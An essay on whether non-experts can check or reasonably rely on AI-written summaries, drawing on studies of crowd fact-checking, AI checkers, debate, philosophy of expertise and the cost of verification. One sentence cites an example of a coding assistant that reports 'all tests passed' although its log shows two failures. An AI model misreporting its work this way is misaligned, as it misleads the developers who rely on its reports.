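Sometimes readers use a summary to help them judge something else. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 200 crowd workers to rate political statements on a six-level scale from true to "pants on fire". The 120 statements came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose experts had already rated them. Half the workers could open web pages about each statement, and the other half could open summaries of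 the same pages by Llama 3, a small model from 2024.

Workers given full pages and workers given summaries both matched the experts' rating 31% of the time. Their ratings were off by an average of 1.27 levels with full pages and 1.30 with summaries, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a difference of only about a sixth of a level in either direction. Workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgements in the same period.

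This is good evidence that summaries can replace full pages for some purposes without a noticeable loss. But 31% is not much better than the 17% expected from guessing, so the full pages did not help the workers much either. About 85% of workers in each group went no further than the first link, so most compared the statement with only one page or summary and would have missed any disagreement between sources. Roitero and colleagues also planted no errors in the summaries, so the experiment does not show whether workers would have noticed them.

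### A second AI as checker

A reader can also ask another AI to check the summary, which is often more accurate than relying on a non-expert. Across all 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

The AI fact-checker's mistakes were also partly predictable. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where the runs disagreed most, the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, more often than the AI's. Using the AI's verdict where it was consistent and the workers' verdict elsewhere raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those workers quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%. A single reader could imitate this by asking a second AI about a statement several times and looking it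 up only if the answers vary. The study did not test that, and a majority verdict from several workers is more accurate than one person's.

AI checkers also find errors that human experts have missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether short summaries were faithful to the news articles they summarized. The articles and summaries came from two older research collections, and experts had already judged them. Two adjudicators then reviewed every disagreement between the models and the experts in the smaller collection, and the first 100 in the larger one.

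According to the paper, both models found unsupported content in 44 summaries that the experts had passed, and the adjudicators agreed with the models on 43 of them. Thirty-four of these summaries came from the larger collection, where a summary passed only if all three experts gave it the highest score for consistency. When both models passed a summary that the experts had failed, the adjudicators agreed with the models less often, in 27 of 40 cases. A flag from both models was therefore strong evidence of an error, but their approval was much weaker evidence that a summary was faithful.

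The adjudicators, who were two of the paper's authors, may have been too generous to the models because they saw the models' reasons before deciding. Irons and colleagues' experiment shows how persuasive such reasons can be. The adjudicators also reviewed only disagreements, so they could not find errors that the experts and both models had missed.

A second AI is less independent of the first than a person is. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes of Claude Sonnet, Gemini and groups of three people on questions about facts, reasoning and AI behaviour. On a scale where 0 means that two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the two models scored 0.60, while people and models scored 0.41. Some of the agreement between two models therefore comes from shared mistakes. This matters most for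 omissions, which the AI judges in Fox and colleagues' study detected only slightly better than chance.

People may also judge less independently when they see an AI's suggestions. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people, some of whom saw three possible answers from Sonnet with a short rationale for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong on its own, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw the suggestions. A method in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them had a similar effect. Overall accuracy changed by only a point or two, because people with help also agreed with more of the models' correct answers. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

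Offering alternative answers did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The screen did not show which answer the model preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions where the model had low confidence, people who saw its two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when that suggestion was wrong.

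### Debate before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers assign this AI a side, so it argues for the correct answer only half the time.

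Early results on debate depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long passages. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. With the same arrangement, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Other research found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting judges answer directly.

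The judge in these experiments cannot see the source text, much like a reader who has only a summary. But debaters who can quote from the source give the judge evidence as well as arguments, so the experiments do not show that arguments alone would be enough.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, on subjects unfamiliar to most people. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the answers in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant.

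Guessing between two possible answers would score 50%. The judges started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate therefore corrected some misconceptions but left judges wrong about 42% of the time. Based on the published percentages, this experiment appears to have had 92 judges. If so, their 57.6% score is not clearly better than guessing. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, which could help a reader decide when to keep checking.

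The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged a debate and their votes carried different weights. Someone reading a summary alone cannot combine votes in this way.

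*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller improvement on more familiar material. People judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct after a debate. After hearing a single adviser, their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both studies support the view that hearing two sides is safer than hearing one. But an adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak comparison, because a current chatbot answering freely would be right more often on most subjects.

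Jain and colleagues also tested a short version of debate, in which workers saw one full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These workers did no better than unaided ones, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. Seeing both arguments prevented the overreliance that a single argument had caused, but it also removed the benefit when the AI was right. One exchange may be too little for a fair test of debate, though it is close to what users get when they ask a chatbot for the case for and against a claim.

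### What each aid can establish

Even an aid that works perfectly answers only some of the questions a reader might have about a summary.

| Aid | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Whether the page backs the claim, if the reader opens it | Whether the page is right |
| Quoted passage | Whether a statement is faithful to that part of the source | Whether the source is sound, and what the passage and the summary leave out |
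| Full source | Whether the summary is faithful, and what it omits from that source | Whether the source is sound, and what other sources would add |
| AI explanation | How the answer might be justified, and sometimes that it contradicts itself | Whether the answer is true |
| Second AI | Which statements deserve a closer look | Errors that both AIs share, and many omissions |
| Debate | Which of two answers has the better case | Errors and omissions that neither debater raises |

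A reader could not tell from a passage of Linus Pauling's writings that he was wrong about vitamin C. They would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a later trial or a review by people in the field. A second AI can help find that evidence, but its verdict alone deserves only as much trust as its record on similar questions justifies.

Passages are a poor guide to what a summary leaves out because of how software selects them. Irons and colleagues' system searched the article for paragraphs that shared words with the question and the answer. If a summary mentions that a drug lowers blood sugar but not its side effects, a search based on that statement will tend to return paragraphs about blood sugar. A reader may then find that every statement matches its passage and never see the paragraph on side effects. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked from retrieved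 passages were faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more key information.

A reader who has the original document can check a summary for omissions by first listing the document's main points. This step helped the AI judges in Fox and colleagues' study. A second AI can make the list, and the reader can then decide which missing points matter, though a non-expert will find some of those decisions hard. When the summary covers a topic rather than a single document, the list can cover only the sources that someone thought to include.

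## When it is reasonable to rely on a summary one cannot check

Non-experts constantly rely on claims they have not checked. A patient takes prescribed tablets without reading the trials, and someone who looks up a war in an encyclopedia seldom follows the footnotes. Most people would call this sensible, since nobody has the time or training to check everything they need to know. Someone who relies on an unchecked AI summary may be doing the same thing, and it would be unfair to hold AI summaries to a standard no other source has to meet.

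### Depending on other people's evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to rely on a claim one cannot check. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, without having the evidence for either. Similarly, a patient may have no evidence for a claim that a doctor has good evidence for, but still have good reason to think the doctor has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that this gives the patient a good reason to believe the claim, although the reason concerns the doctor and not the disease. If it did not, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

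Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Work on the equipment for the experiment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig also thinks that laypeople who insist on judging everything for themselves form cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose themselves. This counts against the usual advice to check AI summaries, because a non-expert who checks can also reject true claims. Denecke and Gabarron's participants marked 14% of the correct medical advice as wrong, and a reader who acts on such misjudgments may be worse informed than one who accepts the summary.

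Hardwig argues, though, that reliance is sound only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. An accurate summary of a paper meets this requirement, because it passes on what the researchers found. The chatbot doesn't need to have done the research itself, just as a journalist doesn't. But when Claude wrote that poetry improves memory by 27%, no one in the chain had evidence for the claim, because the study had not measured memory. Readers can't tell these cases apart by reading the text, so they need some other reason to think that a chatbot's statements are usually based on somebody's evidence.

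### Five kinds of evidence about a source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks where such reasons could come from. He considers a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert offers
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by others, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
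- their track records

A chatbot user usually has one summary instead of two rival experts, but can look for the same kinds of evidence.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments, which rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot judge. A layperson can sometimes judge how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman considers quickness and smoothness much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be quick and smooth too. Chatbots answer this way on almost any subject, so their users can learn little from these signs.

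Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no financial stake in a drug, so its summary may be less slanted than the manufacturer's brochure. But if it faithfully summarises company-funded studies, it will reproduce their bias. Its developer also has an interest in answers that please users.

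Instructions that readers don't see can also slant a summary. In *Generating the Past* (2025), Karell, Shu and colleagues produced conservative and liberal accounts of the same historical events by first giving ChatGPT survey answers typical of each side.

Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can make much use of such evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that trying to settle disputes between experts will not reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. But chatbots are easier to assess than human experts in one respect, because researchers can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and mark the answers. A juror, as Goldman notes, cannot investigate an expert witness's record.

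### Whether agreement between models counts

A user who cannot check a summary can easily ask a second chatbot. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when a second source adds anything. Suppose that X and Y both assert the same statement. The strength of their combined evidence is how many times likelier they are to do so if the statement is true than if it is false:

strength = (chance that X asserts it if true ÷ chance that X asserts it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if false)

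The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y repeats everything X asserts, the second factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y agrees equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong than when X is right.

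Models only partly meet this condition. Shi and colleagues scored the overlap between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's errors at 0.60, where 1 means they always err together. For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and treat 0.60 as an ordinary correlation between their errors.

| Relation between the models' errors | Correct answers, when the models agree | First model's errors revealed by disagreement |
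|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 93% | 36% |
| Identical | 90% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.60, agreement raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 90% to 93%. Disagreement is more useful, because the first model would be wrong on half of the roughly 7% of questions where the models disagreed. A user who marked its answer as wrong whenever they disagreed would catch 36% of its errors and wrongly mark 4% of its correct answers. This method takes little effort, but it would miss most of the errors.

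Agreement between two models should count for more when a question has many possible answers, because models that err independently will rarely give the same wrong one. This advantage shrinks if they use the same sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found that they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. It was among the three most-cited sites in each of the six regions studied, even though only one region's BBC service publishes in English. If a Wikipedia article contains an error, several chatbots may repeat it.

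Human experts share influences too, and Goldman warns that a large group of experts who agree may deserve less weight than a smaller, more independent group. Agreement between models is especially weak evidence that a summary is complete, because two summaries that leave out the same point will not contradict each other.

### An outside assessment

Goldman treats qualifications as a form of agreement, because established experts grant them to people whose knowledge and methods they approve. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is an independent test. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, describes one such project in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. It set up the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark so that people could use evidence instead of marketing to decide when to rely on AI.

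Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the project, appeared in October 2026. Staff had spent ten weeks putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For the first report, they manually assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They compared the answers with their own benchmark answers on five criteria:

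- factuality, including whether the answer represented the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, including balance and not spreading misinformation

Asking every day matters because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A user who asks only once cannot see this.

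The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

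Twenty-two questions are too few to give an error rate for a subject such as benefits law, but the findings identify mistakes that a non-expert can watch for. For example, someone in Glasgow who reads a summary of "UK" rules can ask whether they apply in Scotland without already knowing the answer.

Full Fact (2026) had published a less favourable result in August. In that trial, several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions were different. But someone who read only one of them could have trusted chatbots much more or much less than someone who read only the other.

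### Why a good record may not transfer

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to laypeople. Most people cannot now judge a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check it. People whose predictions or repairs are repeatedly successful can earn the trust of others who do not understand their methods. A chatbot can build a track record in this way when its answers have visible results, such as a printer that starts working again.

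Readers seldom see results that would show whether a summary was right. Someone who reads a summary of why the dinosaurs died out may never discover that part of it was wrong. Users who judge a chatbot by their past experience can count only the errors they discovered, so they will tend to think it more reliable than it is.

Published tests avoid this problem, but their average scores can hide large differences between types of question. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of a test correctly. It might get 98% of the common questions right, which make up four-fifths of the test, and only 58% of the rest. Someone who asks one of the less common questions then has a 42% chance of getting a wrong answer, more than four times the average error rate. People who look up unfamiliar topics may ask such questions more often than they appear on a test.

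In real tests, the accuracy of chatbots varies with the question, the service and the language. In the EBU test, the share of answers with significant issues varied widely between questions. In the October 2026 study of voting information, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Bot Mutiny reports that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. The average for all seven services would have misled users of any one of them. Stanford HAI found that the chatbots it audited performed worse in Hindi. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested language models on questions about British public services and found high levels of inconsistency.

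A chatbot's track record can also go out of date. In a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, chatbots answered every prompt about false claims in the news and were wrong 35% of the time. A year earlier, they had sometimes declined to answer. A user who had learned to trust a chatbot because it declined to answer when it lacked the information would have been relying on outdated evidence.

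The most useful record of a chatbot's accuracy would cover the version the user has, answering the same kind of question in the same language. For most topics, a user will have to rely on a less specific record and allow for a higher error rate than the published one.

### What the user would have done otherwise

A chatbot with a substantial error rate can still be the best source a person has. In its August 2026 test, NPR found that chatbots were less likely than search engines to spread foreign propaganda uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who would otherwise have skimmed the search results therefore had reason to prefer a chatbot on that subject.

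For other subjects, the alternative to an AI summary may be asking a professional. In a September 2025 survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, reported in *Can you trust AI*, about one in five people said they always or often relied on AI for medical matters, and about one in six for financial ones. Those who would otherwise have asked a doctor or a financial adviser may have replaced a better source with a worse one, but even an imperfect summary could have helped those who would have asked nobody.

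Karell and colleagues compared AI summaries with two things people commonly read instead. In their first experiment, 193 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read a blog post by experts at the University of Washington, and half read a GPT-4o summary of about 500 words. Those who read the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions.

The comparison favoured the AI, because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers and told it to include the relevant facts. The second experiment was fairer, because the researchers produced the summaries first and then chose questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. About 1,900 people read either AI summaries or lightly edited Wikipedia articles of similar length, on the Seattle strike and on student protests that began in 1968. The AI's advantage was again 0.48 standard deviations.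 It persisted when people knew that an AI had written the text, and when the researchers had given the text a political slant.

Karell and colleagues found that sentences in the AI summaries tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and suggest that the summaries were easier to read. The experiments measured only what people remembered immediately afterwards, and the researchers had made sure that the tested facts were correct in every version. The results therefore show that a good AI summary can teach facts well. People might learn the errors in a flawed summary just as well, as readers of the misleading car accident summaries did.

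*Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of medical research on 150 online crowd workers. Readers rated AI summaries about as highly as human-written ones for qualities such as simplicity and coherence, but they understood the human-written ones significantly better. So a user who finds an AI summary clear may have understood less of it than they think.

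The human-written texts may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Plain-language medical summaries are written to help laypeople understand research, whereas a Wikipedia article has to serve many kinds of reader. But good plain-language summaries take a long time to write. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which medical writers spent more than 165 minutes on average on each one. Where nobody has written one, a patient's alternative to an AI summary may be a technical abstract that they cannot follow.

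### Conditions for reasonable reliance

These considerations lead to a rough rule. Relying on an unchecked summary is reasonable when:

chance of a material error × cost of the error < extra cost of the best alternative

Whether it is reasonable to rely on a summary depends partly on the time and money the alternative takes and the harm its own errors could cause. The user needs a rough idea of the error rate and the stakes, but does not need to be able to judge the summary.

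When the stakes are low, a rough idea is enough. A person who reads about the Cretaceous extinction before visiting a museum loses little if one date is wrong, and consulting a geologist would waste their time. A voter who asks about a registration deadline has more to lose. In the October test, 5.9% of answers were seriously misleading. At that rate, if checking the election office's website takes two minutes and settles the question, it is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about 34 minutes to avoid such a mistake.

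Relying on a summary is also more reasonable when the decision can be reversed and any error will show up before it does much harm. Someone who follows a summary of how to use a spreadsheet function will soon see whether it works, and can undo the change. A patient who decides against an operation because of a wrong summary may learn of the error only when it is too late to operate.

A user who knows a chatbot's error rate can reasonably rely on it without understanding how it works, just as the layperson in Goldman's example can trust a mechanic whose repairs work. The rate has to be measured on similar questions and include the errors that matter to the user. It also has to be low enough for the stakes, since a user who knows that a third of the answers are wrong has reason to look elsewhere.

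Finally, a reader can rely on a summary when someone else is answerable for it. A doctor who approves an AI-written leaflet risks their professional reputation if it is wrong, so the patient can reasonably rely on the doctor. This works only if the person approving the text has checked it properly. According to a note on Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, an AI assistant drafted the article from an announcement, and the editorial director fact-checked and approved it. Its headline and description mention only failures, whereas Full Fact's own report called the results mixed. The announcement may have had the same emphasis, but a reader who relied on the article's headline would still have got the wrong impression, although the editor responsible can at least correct the article.

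People who pass a summary on have more reason to check it than people who use it only themselves. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that evaluating the evidence for oneself is an appropriate ideal for experts, even if it is not one for everybody. A consultant who copies an unchecked summary into a report gives the client reason to believe that somebody competent has examined the evidence. If nobody has, the client is relying on a chain like the one behind the 27% figure, and the consultant's name on the report gives the client less reason to suspect it.

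## The cost of writing a summary and the cost of checking it

A chatbot writes a summary in seconds. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services, including summarising real company filings, and the simplest set-up took just under ten seconds on average. A full check compares every statement with evidence, so a consultant who checks a summary before passing it on may spend almost as long as reading the sources would have taken.

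The British magazine Prospect suggests seeing how much work checking takes by printing out an article, highlighting every name, date, number, quotation and contestable statement, and marking each one off after checking it against a good primary source or two credible secondary ones. Irons and colleagues' participants took about 46 seconds to judge one answer when they had the full article. At that pace, checking a summary of 100 statements would take about 77 minutes. Those articles were short and written for the public, and participants judged five answers on each, so a non-expert with a long technical document would probably be slower.

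Experts also need time to check work. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on realistic professional tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that a set of these tasks took experts 404 minutes each on average, and that reviewing a finished piece of work took 109. If every AI draft needs a review that long, AI can make the work at most 3.7 times faster, even if it writes instantly and never makes a mistake. The 109 minutes is the time experts spent grading, so an ordinary review might be quicker.

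In 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed a rule of thumb that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it (quoted in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle*, 2019). *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar asymmetry by having language models write false news articles and an AI agent check them with web searches. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing, although machines did both jobs. The articles were deliberately misleading, and a summary of a supplied document should be easier to check.

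### Whether checking gets cheaper too

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is driving the cost of producing work towards zero, while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience

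Computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing, so automation keeps getting cheaper. Experienced people check faster, because they can often foresee how something will turn out, but they also cost more. If doubling a checker's experience doubles their wage, the cost of checking stays the same. An error in a computer program can show up in milliseconds, while an investment in a new company can take years to prove right or wrong. Someone who reads a summary of why the dinosaurs died out may never learn whether it was correct.

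Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that a growing number of tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, because each firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release from Catalini's business school, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology". This goes further than the paper's equation, in which experience shortens checking time. The paper also recommends tools that make AI output easier to inspect. Its equations describe how the two costs would interact, but it doesn't measure how fast either is changing.

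Summaries are also harder to check than some accounts of the paper suggest. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, lists summarising text, generating images and writing code as uses whose output people can check quickly. People can see at once whether a picture shows the lighthouse they asked for, but they can't tell whether a summary is accurate just from how well it reads.

### When checking is cheap

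For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but is trivial to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible, although confirming a correct answer takes a split second. An unreliable AI can still be useful for such tasks, because rejecting a wrong answer takes almost no effort.

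Computer code is often easy to check because a programmer can run it and see what it does. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so code that passes them can still be faulty, but a failed test is strong evidence of a fault.

Mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof. They or an AI translate it into a formal language such as Lean, and software confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians used to depend largely on trust because, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, nobody can personally verify every result. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow, specialised work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that AI now makes it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

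On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean, software that checks proofs, catches this kind of mistake. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not.

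A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more. The attempt lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, and Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Lean would reject any proof of it. The greater danger is a correct proof of a different statement. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

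Lean still greatly reduces the work. In easy cases, an expert reads a few lines instead of a whole proof. In hard cases, the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, or the code is too large for an ordinary computer to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician who tried to check it had to borrow a much larger computer because the first one ran out of memory.

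### Why a prose summary has no such test

Lean can check a proof because every term has an exact definition and every step has to follow fixed rules, but prose has neither. DeepSeek's summary called a procedure on the veins of the leg "safe and effective" without defining how much risk counts as safe or how much benefit counts as effective. Whether the claim is true also depends on evidence from patients, which may be weak or contradictory. No program can test whether a summary is complete until someone decides what it should contain, and a surgeon and a patient would want different things from the same paper.

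Even when a test is conclusive, a written report of its result can be wrong. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check other AI output, begins with a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when its log records two failures. The tests detected the failures, but a developer who reads only the report will be misled.

A reader can check some parts of a summary quickly, for example by searching the source for a figure. But a missing figure is stronger evidence that the summary is wrong than a matching figure is that it is right, because a summary can copy a number correctly and still misuse it.

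In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that something like formal checking will spread to all knowledge work. Documents would come with a checklist showing that Claude, Gemini and GPT had confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. Such a checklist would be useful, since Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker judged sentences more accurately than individual workers did. But a chatbot's approval is a judgement that can be wrong, whereas the proof checker Lean approves a proof by applying the rules of logic.

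### What AI can take off the checker's hands

Ahuja measured how much human checking AI can replace. The study compared three tools: a plain one, one that cited a passage and gave a confidence level for each item, and one that did both and also reread its output. For each tool, Ahuja calculated what share of the output a person would have to review, starting with the lowest-confidence items, to keep the remaining errors to 1%.

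With the plain tool, the reviewer had to check everything, because nothing indicated where to start. The second tool, with citations and stated confidence, cut this to 49%, and the third, with rereading, cut it to 44%. The remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests with the second tool and 16 of 20 with the third. The extra running time was about 12 seconds, which is trivial next to a reviewer's time, though Ahuja considers it significant.

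The saving does not seem to extend to summaries. Given one correct and one incorrect item from a summary, the tools would have given the correct one higher confidence only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A reviewer who skipped the half of a summary in which the tools were most confident would miss nearly as many errors as one who skipped half at random. Ahuja also scored summaries only on whether the quoted passages appeared in the source, not on whether they supported the claims.

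Machine checking is becoming more efficient. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* describes AI checkers that list the unsupported passages in an answer. An empty list means no alarm, so a program that needs only a yes or no can stop the checker as soon as it begins the first entry or closes the list without one. This saves computing time, but the reader still has to decide whether an alarm is justified.

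The human part of checking can shrink as well. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, quoted passages cut the time per judgement by 28%, with no significant loss of accuracy, but the effort of writing has fallen much faster. For prose, Catalini and colleagues' argument holds if "does not get cheaper" is changed to "gets cheaper slowly". For mathematics, AI has greatly reduced the work of checking. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, which is consistent with the overlap that Shi and colleagues found between Claude's and Gemini's errors.

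### Calculating the net gain

Whether a summary is worth having depends on all these costs together. The net gain is the time saved after subtracting checking, repairs and the cost of undetected errors:

Net gain = M − G − C − p × d × F − p × (1 − d) × L

- M is the number of minutes the task would take without AI.
- G is the time spent prompting the chatbot and waiting for the summary.
- C is the time spent checking, including time lost to false alarms.
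- p is the chance that the summary contains a material error.
- d is the detection rate, here the chance that the check finds that error.
- F is the time needed to repair an error once someone has found it.
- L is the cost of an undetected error, in minutes, whoever bears it.

Suppose the task takes two hours without AI (M = 120) and prompting takes five minutes (G = 5). One summary in five contains a material error (p = 0.2). Repairing the error takes half an hour if the reader finds it (F = 30), and missing it wastes five hours (L = 300). An expert checks for 20 minutes and finds the error 80% of the time. A non-expert can glance over the summary for five minutes and find it 10% of the time, or work through the sources for 110 minutes and find it 70% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and measured detection rates vary widely.

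After prompting and checking, the expert has 95 of the 120 minutes left. On average, repairs take 4.8 minutes (0.2 × 0.8 × 30) and undetected errors take another 12 (0.2 × 0.2 × 300), so the net gain is 78.2 minutes.

| Check | Minutes spent checking | Detection rate | Minutes saved before undetected errors | Cost of undetected errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert check | 20 | 80% | 90.2 | 12 | 78.2 |
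| Non-expert's glance | 5 | 10% | 109.4 | 54 | 55.4 |
| Non-expert's full check | 110 | 70% | 0.8 | 18 | −17.2 |

The glance ranks first on time saved alone, at 109.4 minutes, but the expert check has the larger net gain. Lijo describes the same problem with two analysts. Each receives an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, which looks faster but leaves the two errors for someone else to find.

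The glance also achieves very little. A user who skipped it would have a net gain of 55 minutes, only 0.4 minutes less. The full check would use up nearly all the time the summary saved, and the errors it missed would turn the small remainder into a loss.

### When errors cost more or less

The best choice depends heavily on L, the time lost to an undetected error. The glance saves more time overall than the expert check if L is below about 137 minutes, but it loses time overall if L is above about 608 minutes. The expert check saves time overall until L reaches about 2,255 minutes, or nearly 38 hours.

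Lijo calls a figure like the 608 minutes the "break-even defect cost" and recommends that productivity studies report it. It is the time saved divided by the extra chance of letting an error through, here 109.4 ÷ 0.18. Readers who know roughly how much time an error would lose them can then judge whether the tool saves time overall.

With these numbers, a full check is never the non-expert's best choice. It is better than a glance only when an undetected error wastes more than 905 minutes. At that point both lose time, and the non-expert would do better to work without AI or ask an expert.

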